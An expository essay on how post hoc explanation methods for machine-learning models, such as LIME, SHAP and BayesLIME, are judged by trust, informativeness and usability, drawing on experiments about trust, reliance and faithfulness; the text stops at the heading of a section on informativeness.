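# Trust, informativeness and usability as criteria for judging interpretability methods

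## What are post hoc explanations, and what are they expected to achieve?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer program has fitted to data. A bank, for instance, can give the program past loan applications and records of who repaid, and the fitted model then estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay. Many such models contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why one applicant received 0.60 and another 0.20. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction or behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Research on these procedures makes up a large part of explainable AI (XAI). Researchers commonly recommend a procedure by arguing that it earns people's trust, informs them or is easy to use.

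### Why a good test score may not be enough

Developers usually judge a model by training it on part of the data and counting how often it is right on the rest. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that people want explanations as well because this score does not match the real consequences of using the model. The score is calculated only from predictions and correct answers, so it leaves out some of what people want from a model. For example, a hiring algorithm should promote productivity while also being ethical and legal, but developers have no function that measures ethics and so cannot train a model to maximise it.

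Deploying the model can also create the mismatch. Lipton cites a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict the probability of death from pneumonia, which assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would give these patients less aggressive care, removing what had kept their risk low. The asthma rule would still pass a test on held-back records from the same hospitals, because those records contain the same pattern.

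Sometimes a model is right for reasons that don't hold outside the data set. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Anyone who relied on that score alone would have deployed it. Their explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

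Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they have not managed to state the whole problem formally, a condition they call incompleteness. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify and reason about a tracking system's uncertainty over a missile's position, but they cannot do the same for a consideration left out of the problem. The argument also implies that some systems need no explanation, such as those for sorting postal codes or avoiding aircraft collisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that this is either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and validated the problem so well that they accept the system's decisions, even if it is imperfect.

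### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One response is to choose a model simple enough to read. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, and cites interpretability as a motive. Short decision trees are attractive for the same reason. But a model's type doesn't determine whether it is readable. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails that test, as does a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network might do better than either.

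Post hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so the developer gives up no accuracy to get an explanation. However, nothing in the training ties the explanation to the model's computation, so the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what the model computes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces this difficulty to standard training, which optimises only for prediction. It allows that post hoc methods can succeed on such a model, but without a guarantee. Some critics would abandon post hoc methods that mislead, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes for cases where efforts at explanation fail altogether.

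One form of post hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction, such as +0.30 for an applicant's income. The usual counterpart for images is a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. Saliency maps typically use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for that exact image, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

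An explanation by example retrieves past cases that the model represents in a similar way, much as a doctor might refer to earlier patients. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the output to change, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been smaller. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) precisely defines a closely related idea, the contrastive explanation, as a set of features whose values can be changed, with all others fixed, to change the prediction, provided that no smaller subset would suffice.

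Explanations can also be written in prose. Lipton describes work by Krening and colleagues, who trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to produce what players would say, so its sentences could be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful to how the action was chosen. Chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text a language model generates on the way to an answer, now raises a similar worry. It is not strictly post hoc, because no separate procedure produces it after training, but people still read it as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that it can persuade them without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

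### LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that it explains one prediction at a time. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs no access to the model's inner workings and only has to run the model on inputs it selects.

1. Represent the message as a list of the words present in it.
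2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as its distance from the original message grows.
5. Fit a linear model to these records, allowing it to use at most K words.

The weights of the K chosen words are the explanation. In symbols, the last step looks for the simple model *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

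$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the model being explained, *x* is the original message, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is that copy written as a string with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word deleted. *D* measures distance, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. To stay within the limit of K words, the software first selects words with the lasso, a form of regression that forces most word weights to zero, and then fits the remaining word weights by least squares. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In 2016, an explanation of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies, took under three seconds on a laptop, while one for the image network Inception took around ten minutes.

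Each step involves a choice that can fail. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot express that the reason was the colour of the whole image. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the original input, no straight-line fit will be faithful there, though the software can measure and report the error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to noise from the random sampling in the second step because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, since it leaves open whether the explanation deserves trust.

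### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the winnings of a group among its members. In SHAP the members are features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a particular person and the base value, which is the average output when no features are known. Write *v*(*S*) for the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *M* features in the full set *N*, the attribution to feature *i* is

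$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in some order, recording how much the expected output changes when feature *i* appears, and averaging that change over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

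Suppose a made-up loan model uses two features. Its output is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only income known, 0.20 with only debt known, and 0.60 with both. Two features allow two orders:

| Order | Movement when income appears | Movement when debt appears |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
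| Average | +0.30 | 0 |

The base value (0.30) and the attributions for income (0.30) and debt (0) sum to the output of 0.60, as they should. But debt did change the output in both comparisons. It lowered the estimate by 0.10 on its own and raised it by 0.10 once income was known, perhaps because high earners with existing loans tend to have a record of repayment. A loan officer would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model ignores debt.

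Létoffé and colleagues present a starker case, a small regression tree with two features that can each be 0 or 1. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, regardless of the second. For an input where both are 1, changing the first feature is therefore the only way to change the output. Yet its two effects are +1/4 and −1/4, which cancel to a SHAP score of 0, while the second feature scores 0.25. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already demonstrated the same kind of failure for exact Shapley values, so better approximation would not fix it. The 2023 paper concludes that we should expect these values to mislead decision makers. This goes further than its proofs, which establish that the scores go wrong for some models and inputs, but not how common such models are in practice.

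Lundberg and Lee use a theorem to justify choosing the Shapley value over other ways of dividing credit among features. The theorem shows that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. First, the attributions and the base value must sum to the model's output. Second, a feature that is absent from the input must receive zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination with the other features, its attribution must not fall.

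The theorem applies only once someone has defined *v*. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a value. Lundberg and Lee define *v* as the expected output given the known features, and offer shortcuts for estimating it. The first draws the unknown features from the data as though they were independent of the known ones. The second also assumes that the model is linear, and replaces the unknown features with their averages. Income and debt are hardly independent among real applicants, so the first shortcut would pair small incomes with debts that no such applicant could have run up. The output of 0.20 for "debt only" would be based partly on these unrealistic pairs. Filling in missing values differently can change the attributions, even for the same model and applicant.

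Exact computation is also slow, since *M* features have 2<sup>M</sup> subsets, which is over a million for twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's remedy, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. They proved that a linear fit to altered copies of the input recovers the Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula. This formula favours copies that keep very few features as much as copies that keep nearly all of them, whereas LIME gives little weight to copies far from the original. LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that as a result its numbers can violate the summing property, the consistency property, or both.

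### Where the three criteria come from

The theorem sets conditions on numbers, but it doesn't establish whether seeing them helps a loan officer. Several papers list what explanations should achieve. Lipton gives five aims: trust, causality (clues to what causes what in the world), transferability to conditions unlike those of training, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Lipton omits usability, which Doshi-Velez and Kim include along with trust, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness and causality. They leave out informativeness, but they call a method usable if it provides information that helps users accomplish a task, which Lipton would largely count as informativeness.

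Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list usability among the influences on trust. They write that people tend to trust a model more when it gives them information that helps with their task, and that an explanation the user can query is more usable than a fixed text. They cite no experiment for either claim there. If they are right, trust and usability are not independent criteria, and a high score for trust may partly reflect a pleasant interface.

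The longest list of goals is in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which sorts the papers it reviews under nine goals. Its table lists trustworthiness (9 papers), informativeness (111, with one entered twice) and confidence (15) separately. Usability is not on the list; the closest goal is accessibility, which concerns the involvement of non-expert users. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that several authors regard trustworthiness as the primary aim of explainable AI, so its low count is striking. The count for informativeness is probably high partly because the category is broad and includes nearly every method for extracting rules from a model. "Confidence" in the table refers to the stability of the model, not to how sure a person feels about a prediction.

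None of these four lists contains trust, informativeness and usability together. The three are selected from longer lists, and no agreed standard supports the selection. Other selections remain in use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) starts from predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance, while *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, keeps usability and trust as separate categories among several. Trust, informativeness and usability all concern the person who receives the explanation, which makes them awkward to measure, because no calculation on the model alone can determine whether an explanation meets them.

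### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to actual use. In the most demanding kind, called application-grounded, the intended users carry out all or part of the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students take a test after receiving hints on their homework. They add that researchers should also compare the method with explanations that people produce for one another, a baseline that is much harder to beat than no explanation.

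Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks because specialists are expensive. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. They may also be given an explanation and an input and asked to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, which measures simulatability. Or they may be asked what change to the input would produce a different output. A wrong prediction shows that the participant has misunderstood something, which a preference between explanations can't show because it only records an impression.

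Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features with a non-zero weight. One proxy for faithfulness is faithfulness correlation. The researcher replaces subsets of the features, records how far the model's score drops each time, and checks whether the drops track the sums of the attributions for those features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight ways of measuring faithfulness, including this one, and argues that the concept leaves open choices that are made differently in each measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate where earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model or the proxy. They also accept proxies for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

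Most published work seems to rely on proxies rather than tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested tests with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, turned out to report a human study. That percentage is almost certainly too low. The team searched for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", but did not include "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated a method with users. Human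 studies can also be weak. Of the 128, 13 did not report how many people took part, many recruited college students, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

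## What does it mean to trust a model whose predictions are uncertain?

Here, trust means a person's willingness to depend on a model when its output may be wrong and a mistake would do harm. A loan officer trusts a model in this sense when she approves an applicant because the model estimates a 0.60 probability of repayment. Even if the estimate is exactly right, about four in ten such applicants will default.

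### Four senses of trust

Lipton complains that researchers promise trust without saying which of several things they mean by it. In the simplest sense, trusting a model means expecting it to perform well. In that sense, a model that is accurate enough already deserves trust, and an explanation adds nothing. Trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model, and people may feel more at ease with one they understand, even if the understanding serves no other purpose.

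Trusting a model can also mean expecting it to do well at what a person wants from it, which its training may not have captured. In Lipton's example, a model forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. Someone could trust its forecasts to be accurate, but not trust it to account for racial bias in the training data or for its own contribution to over-policing in some neighbourhoods.

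Finally, trust can mean being comfortable handing over control. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a loan officer and two models each judge the same 100 applications, and each gets 90 right. Model A gets the same ten wrong as the officer, so the bank loses nothing by letting it decide alone. Model B gets ten wrong that the officer gets right. If model B decided alone, the bank would still make ten mistakes, but it would miss the chance to do better, because for every application, at least one of them is right. To benefit, the officer would have to work out who is right in the 20 cases where they disagree. An explanation might help with that, whereas an accuracy score can't distinguish model A from model B.

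### When is trust warranted?

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, base their definition of trust in a model on trust between people. They call whatever a person expects of the model a "contract", such as giving correct predictions or not discriminating by race. In their definition, a person trusts the model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust is therefore always specific to a contract, and a model may deserve it under one but not another.

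The definition also requires risk. The loan officer can trust the model only if they see a default as both undesirable and possible. Many experiments fail this condition. Jacovi and colleagues searched ERASER, a collection of seven language data sets that researchers use to test explanations, for tasks that would take a person real effort and where a mistake would do some harm. Only two or three qualified. In their view, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor whether the model deserves it.

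Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct predictions from its mistakes. Suppose a credit model is right only half the time, but an explanation reveals that it is right much more often for some groups of applicants. A loan officer can now trust the model for those groups, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. This standard is demanding for feature attribution, because a chart that gives income a score of +0.30 describes one prediction and does not in itself show where the model tends to fail.

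A model is trustworthy under a contract if it can keep that contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both better interfaces and better models, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be right. But the user would trust it just as much if someone made its predictions worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model always keeps the contract.

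A researcher can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the model really is (for example by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the amount of change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The amount must also depend on how badly the researcher damages the model and how much of the damage people see, so it would be hard to compare between experiments. Finding no change after severe damage would still be informative. If a procedure produced equally convincing charts for a working model and a broken one, any trust that people gained from them would be unwarranted.

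Warranted trust in a model can come from testing, provided that the test cases resemble those the model will face. It can also come from the model's reasoning, but only if the person understands how the model really reaches its output and recognises that as a sensible way to do so. A layperson might follow every step of a short decision tree for a specialist medical task without knowing whether the steps are sensible.

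Explanations should sometimes reduce trust. Jacovi and colleagues include warranted distrust of an untrustworthy model among the aims of explainable AI. Showing only that explanations raised trust is therefore not enough to show that they helped.

### Three uncertainties, and one thing that no probability covers

People can trust a model, one of its predictions or an explanation without trusting the other two. A loan officer might trust a model over a year's lending but hesitate over an applicant it scores at 0.52. The officer might also accept a prediction but doubt the chart that explains it. Each kind of trust calls for different information about uncertainty.

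The probability the model assigns to its prediction, called model confidence, shows how uncertain the prediction is. This helps the officer only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the applicants given a 0.60 probability of repaying do repay.

The explanation method has an uncertainty of its own. LIME fits its linear model to a random sample of altered copies, and another sample would give somewhat different weights. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed a version called BayesLIME that reports how uncertain the weights are. It assumes that the model's output for an altered copy *z* is a weighted sum of the features present plus an error:

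$$f(z)=\sum_i \phi_i z'_i+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tau^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the weight of feature *i*, and *z′*<sub>i</sub> is one if the copy keeps that feature and zero if not. π<sub>x</sub>(*z*) is the closeness weight from ordinary LIME. Dividing the variance τ² by this weight allows larger errors for copies far from the original input. The software uses the recorded outputs to calculate a probability distribution for each φ<sub>i</sub> and reports a credible interval, a range that contains 95% of the distribution. The centre of the distribution is the number LIME would have given with the same closeness weights.

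Slack and colleagues applied this to one person in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. With 100 altered copies, the intervals of several features overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrower and "Female" clearly ranked first. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory rankings for the two sample sizes, with no warning that the ranking from 100 copies was unreliable. The number of copies needed grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so an interval half as wide takes about four times as many copies.

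Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, uncertainty about the weights falls to zero, but uncertainty about the error ε converges to the mismatch between the linear model and the model being explained. A user could therefore see very narrow intervals around the weights of a linear model that fits badly, which is why BayesLIME reports the two uncertainties separately. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) describes another way to obtain intervals, used by CXPlain, which trains a second model to produce the attributions and estimates their variance by resampling.

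These intervals measure uncertainty in the explanation, not in the model's prediction. The software might place income's contribution between +0.29 and +0.31 for an applicant who is about as likely to default as to repay. An officer would be wrong to take that narrow interval as a sign that the prediction is safe.

A person's uncertainty about their own judgement is the hardest kind to see, and researchers usually ask people to report it, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. These reports measure confidence rather than trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe trusted systems as those that have the confidence of their users, but an experienced officer can be confident in a prediction without depending on the model, because she had already reached the same conclusion.

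All three uncertainties can in principle be expressed as numbers, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's category of incompleteness, which covers considerations that nobody put into the problem, can't be. One of their examples is a clinical system that recommends treatment to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it. The system might give a well-calibrated 95% probability that a drug would lower a patient's cholesterol, but this figure would not cover the chance that the patient stops taking the drug. A more precise probability would not help a doctor decide whether to trust the system in Lipton's third sense, for the real objective.

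### Questionnaires and reliance

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. Some write a single question for their own study. Others use an established questionnaire, such as the scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, the trust scale of Hoffman and colleagues or Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire. Established questionnaires differ in what they measure. Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, for instance, has sections on perceived reliability and technical competence, but also on personal attachment and on whether users understand how to operate the system. If researchers use all of it, a more usable system will score higher on trust partly because some of the statements measure usability.

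Another way to study trust is to observe reliance, which is what people do with the model's output. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. Appropriate reliance avoids both over-reliance, which is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is overriding it when it is right.

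These definitions require a correct answer to compare with, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may not have one. Uncertain predictions create another problem, because researchers who use these definitions judge a decision by its outcome. If a well-calibrated model gives applicants a 0.90 probability of repayment, about one in ten will default. A loan officer who approves them all has acted sensibly, but a researcher who applies the definitions case by case will count every default as over-reliance.

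Some researchers treat reliance as trust. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts switching to the AI's answer as trust, and as "warranted trust" when the AI was right. Given explanations in text, participants with no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong. Their trust barely depended on whether the AI was right, so most of it can't have been warranted in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues, even when the paper counts it as such. Participants with experience of AI were more selective, switching in 51.1% of the cases where the AI was right and 36.9% of the cases where it was wrong.

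People can also rely on a model they don't trust, perhaps because they know too little to decide alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) therefore treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about how to act. It adds that records of real chatbot conversations show what users typed next, but little about what they believed or later decided.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured both. Their 298 online participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out, with the help of a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Roughly half saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the others had to give their own answer before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation highlighting the three features that best supported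 the prediction. At the end, everyone completed a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire.

Self-reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with the agreement rate, and the same with the switch rate. It therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because an agreement rate based on 15 cases is a rough measure, which weakens the correlation. Even so, Spillner and colleagues could reasonably conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI, yet they relied on it just as much.

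A high rate of agreement with an AI may only mean that a person would have given the same answers anyway. Spillner and colleagues make this point about agreement in general, and it applies to over-reliance too. A participant who wrongly expects a student to drop out and then sees the AI make the same mistake will count as over-reliant, even though they didn't rely on the AI. The switch rate avoids this problem, but researchers can only calculate it if participants answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and that requirement may change their behaviour. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggested that answering first reduces over-reliance, but in Spillner and colleagues' experiment it increased over-reliance.

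The timing of the prediction also reversed the apparent effect of explanations. Among people who saw the prediction immediately, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.25 without explanations and 3.09 with them. Among people who answered first, it was 3.20 without and 3.34 with. Two researchers who each tested only one of these procedures would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions. Both procedures also measured trust with little at stake, since the students' futures were imaginary and participants received £3.

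*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a stronger relationship in a fact-checking experiment. People's trust in the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow its advice, which leaves over four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Trust had a correlation of −0.29 with their use of the underlying evidence, so people who trusted the AI less tended to check more, which is often what a designer should want. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations, but interprets the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance" instead of trust. Under that interpretation, people's reports of their reliance differ from their actual reliance, so the gap between their answers and their behaviour is harder to dismiss as a matter of wording.

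Asking people about trust might alter what they do next. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, and it prompted Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) to study how trust questionnaires influence reliance on AI. Spillner and colleagues avoided the problem by asking their questions after the last decision, but the effect could influence the results of an experiment that asks after every decision.

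### The model's confidence and the person's own

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, examined how trust and reliance depend on people's own confidence and the model's, and whether explanations add anything once people know how confident the model is. They recruited 112 people in the United States to predict whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the model's assistance and gave a final answer. After 12 practice cases with feedback, they completed 16 more. After each of these, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model, how well they understood it and how much they trusted its prediction for that person.

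Participants received one of four levels of assistance:

- the model's prediction alone
- the prediction and the model's confidence in it
- the prediction, the model's confidence and figures on how reliable the model was for high and low earners
- all of this, plus SHAP charts for the individual prediction and for the model as a whole

The researchers selected cases on which the model was right 75% of the time, about as often as people were without help. Four of the 16 cases were easy for both people and the model, four were hard for both, and the other eight were easy for only one of them.

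When participants were confident about a case, they trusted the model's prediction 5% more but relied on it 7.8% less. High model confidence had smaller effects, raising trust by 3.7% and reliance by 2.4%. Participants' confidence could raise trust but lower reliance if people approve of a prediction that matches what they already believe but don't need it. However, the researchers varied participants' confidence by choosing easy and hard cases, so difficulty could have affected trust in other ways.

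These ratings also show that agreement can be misleading. In 29% of the cases where the final answer matched the model's, participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. They reported 33% more reliance when they switched to the model's answer than when they didn't, but only 5.5% more trust.

Papantonis and Belle report no overall difference in trust between the four levels of assistance, but the levels differed in how much people's trust responded to the model's confidence. Participants who saw only the prediction and its confidence trusted high-confidence predictions 6.3% more than low-confidence ones. Those who also saw the reliability figures showed no significant difference. With SHAP charts added, the difference returned, at 8.4%. Papantonis and Belle suggest that a reasonable-looking explanation overcame the doubt created by the poor reliability figure for high earners. If so, the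 return of the difference was not clearly an improvement, since people may have been responding to how plausible the chart looked.

The reliability figures were confusing. Papantonis and Belle call them recall, the share of actual high earners (or low earners) that the model identifies. But participants read on the screen that when the model predicts more than $100,000, it is correct 59% of the time, which describes precision, the share of its "high earner" predictions that are right. If the figures were recall, participants received wrong information about how far to trust these predictions.

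Explanations improved understanding. Of the people who saw SHAP charts, 64.3% correctly identified which feature had mattered most for a particular person, while none of the other participants did. Selection could explain part of this advantage, because people assigned to the charts had to pass a short test on reading them to take part. Their final answers were not clearly more accurate than those of people who saw only the model's confidence. In this experiment, understanding a model better, trusting it more and making better decisions with it were separate results.

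### Whether people notice an unfaithful explanation

If an explanation is unfaithful, any trust it creates is not based on the model's real reasoning. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people take this into account. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to recommend. For each image, participants saw a saliency map and a score between 0 and 1 for how faithful the map was to the model, both invented by the researchers. The map highlighted either the region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants were asked to assume that each image came from a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate. They answered on a scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2).

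In one task, the models distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, so the doctors were the experts. In another, they distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught the students but not the doctors to do, so expertise was not tied to profession. The table gives the average change in the trust score, with an asterisk marking statistically significant changes.

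| Change in the explanation | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | Students, butterflies (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high faithfulness score | 0.23 | 1.81* | −0.10 | 1.50* |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low faithfulness score | 0.00 | 1.11* | 0.25 | 1.05* |
| High instead of low faithfulness score, relevant region | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
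| High instead of low faithfulness score, irrelevant region | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.80* | 0.05 |

Experts gave much higher scores when the map matched what they knew. The same happened in a third task, on two species of butterfly, where the researchers taught both groups. This is partly sensible, because a faithful map that highlights the wrong part of the lung is good evidence that the model relies on the wrong region. But a map with a faithfulness score of 0.05 gives almost no evidence about the model, and the doctors still trusted the model 1.11 points more when such a map highlighted the right region. They credited the model with reasoning that the map could not show it had used.

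Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies. Students judging X-rays hardly responded to the faithfulness score, although some of them wrote that they had used it. (The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but the asterisks in its tables fit a threshold of about 0.0014, which is 0.05 divided by its 36 tests.) Outside experiments, saliency maps rarely come with a faithfulness score, so even laypeople who would use one usually can't.

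The paper also alternates between the questions of what affects trust in the model and what affects trust in the explanation. Participants said only whether they would recommend the model. A doctor who rejected a model after seeing an irrelevant region highlighted may have distrusted the model, the explanation or both, and the answers don't show which.

### Does trust require an explanation?

Many organisations claim that trusting a model requires interpretability, meaning insight into how the model works. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, quotes the US standards body NIST, Google's advice to developers and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* to this effect, and argues that they are mistaken. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust it. Shen's paper is subtitled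 "Interpretability is not necessary or sufficient, while black-box interaction is necessary and sufficient". Black-box interaction means running the model at will on any input.

The argument builds on the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues. Shen specifies a contract as the data the model will face, the tasks it must perform on them and a rule for deciding whether it has succeeded. How far the model deserves trust is then a probability,

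$$P(\text{the model meets the contract}\mid \mathcal{B}),$$

where 𝓑 is all the available evidence about the model's behaviour. Someone who can run the model on any data and task can test it against the contract directly. Running it is therefore sufficient, and looking inside is unnecessary. In the other direction, Shen argues that knowledge of a complex model's workings is not enough by itself. Doctors don't accept a drug on theoretical grounds without a trial, and programmers test their code as well as reading it.

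The claim that explanations are unnecessary is sound under its assumptions, which include a contract that someone can write as a computable test and data that represent future cases. Both are missing when a problem is incomplete in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. For example, anyone free to run the pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk could have found that rule without looking inside, by comparing the model's output for the same patient with and without asthma. But they would first have needed a reason to try asthma rather than one of the many other features. Shen concedes most of this, granting that interpretability can cope with contracts that nobody has fully specified, needs less data and is especially good at revealing failures. If feature importance shows that an image classifier uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, a developer can predict that it will fail on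 sauce without spoons before collecting any such images.

In the body of the paper, Shen claims only that running the model is necessary for "many real problems", which is weaker than the subtitle suggests. Shen accepts that knowledge of the internals can be enough for simple models and contracts. For example, a bank could read a five-line decision tree and establish that it never uses an applicant's postcode.

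Shen's conclusion is also about how people can find out whether a model deserves trust, whereas the experiments examine what makes people feel trust. Papantonis and Belle found no overall increase in trust from SHAP charts, so explanations do not reliably produce it. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study placed more trust in models whose maps were almost worthless as evidence. Shen describes this danger as a second trust problem, since a person who uses an explanation has to decide whether to trust it as well as the model.

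LIME and Kernel SHAP do not fit neatly on either side of Shen's division, because they explain a model only by running it. Shen notes that such methods use black-box access to approximate answers about a model's workings, and that an inaccurate answer provides no insight into those workings. A developer can test the answer as a prediction about the model's behaviour. If LIME gives the word "Posting" a large weight towards atheism, the developer can delete the word from messages that LIME did not use and count how often the model's label changes.

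## When is an explanation informative?

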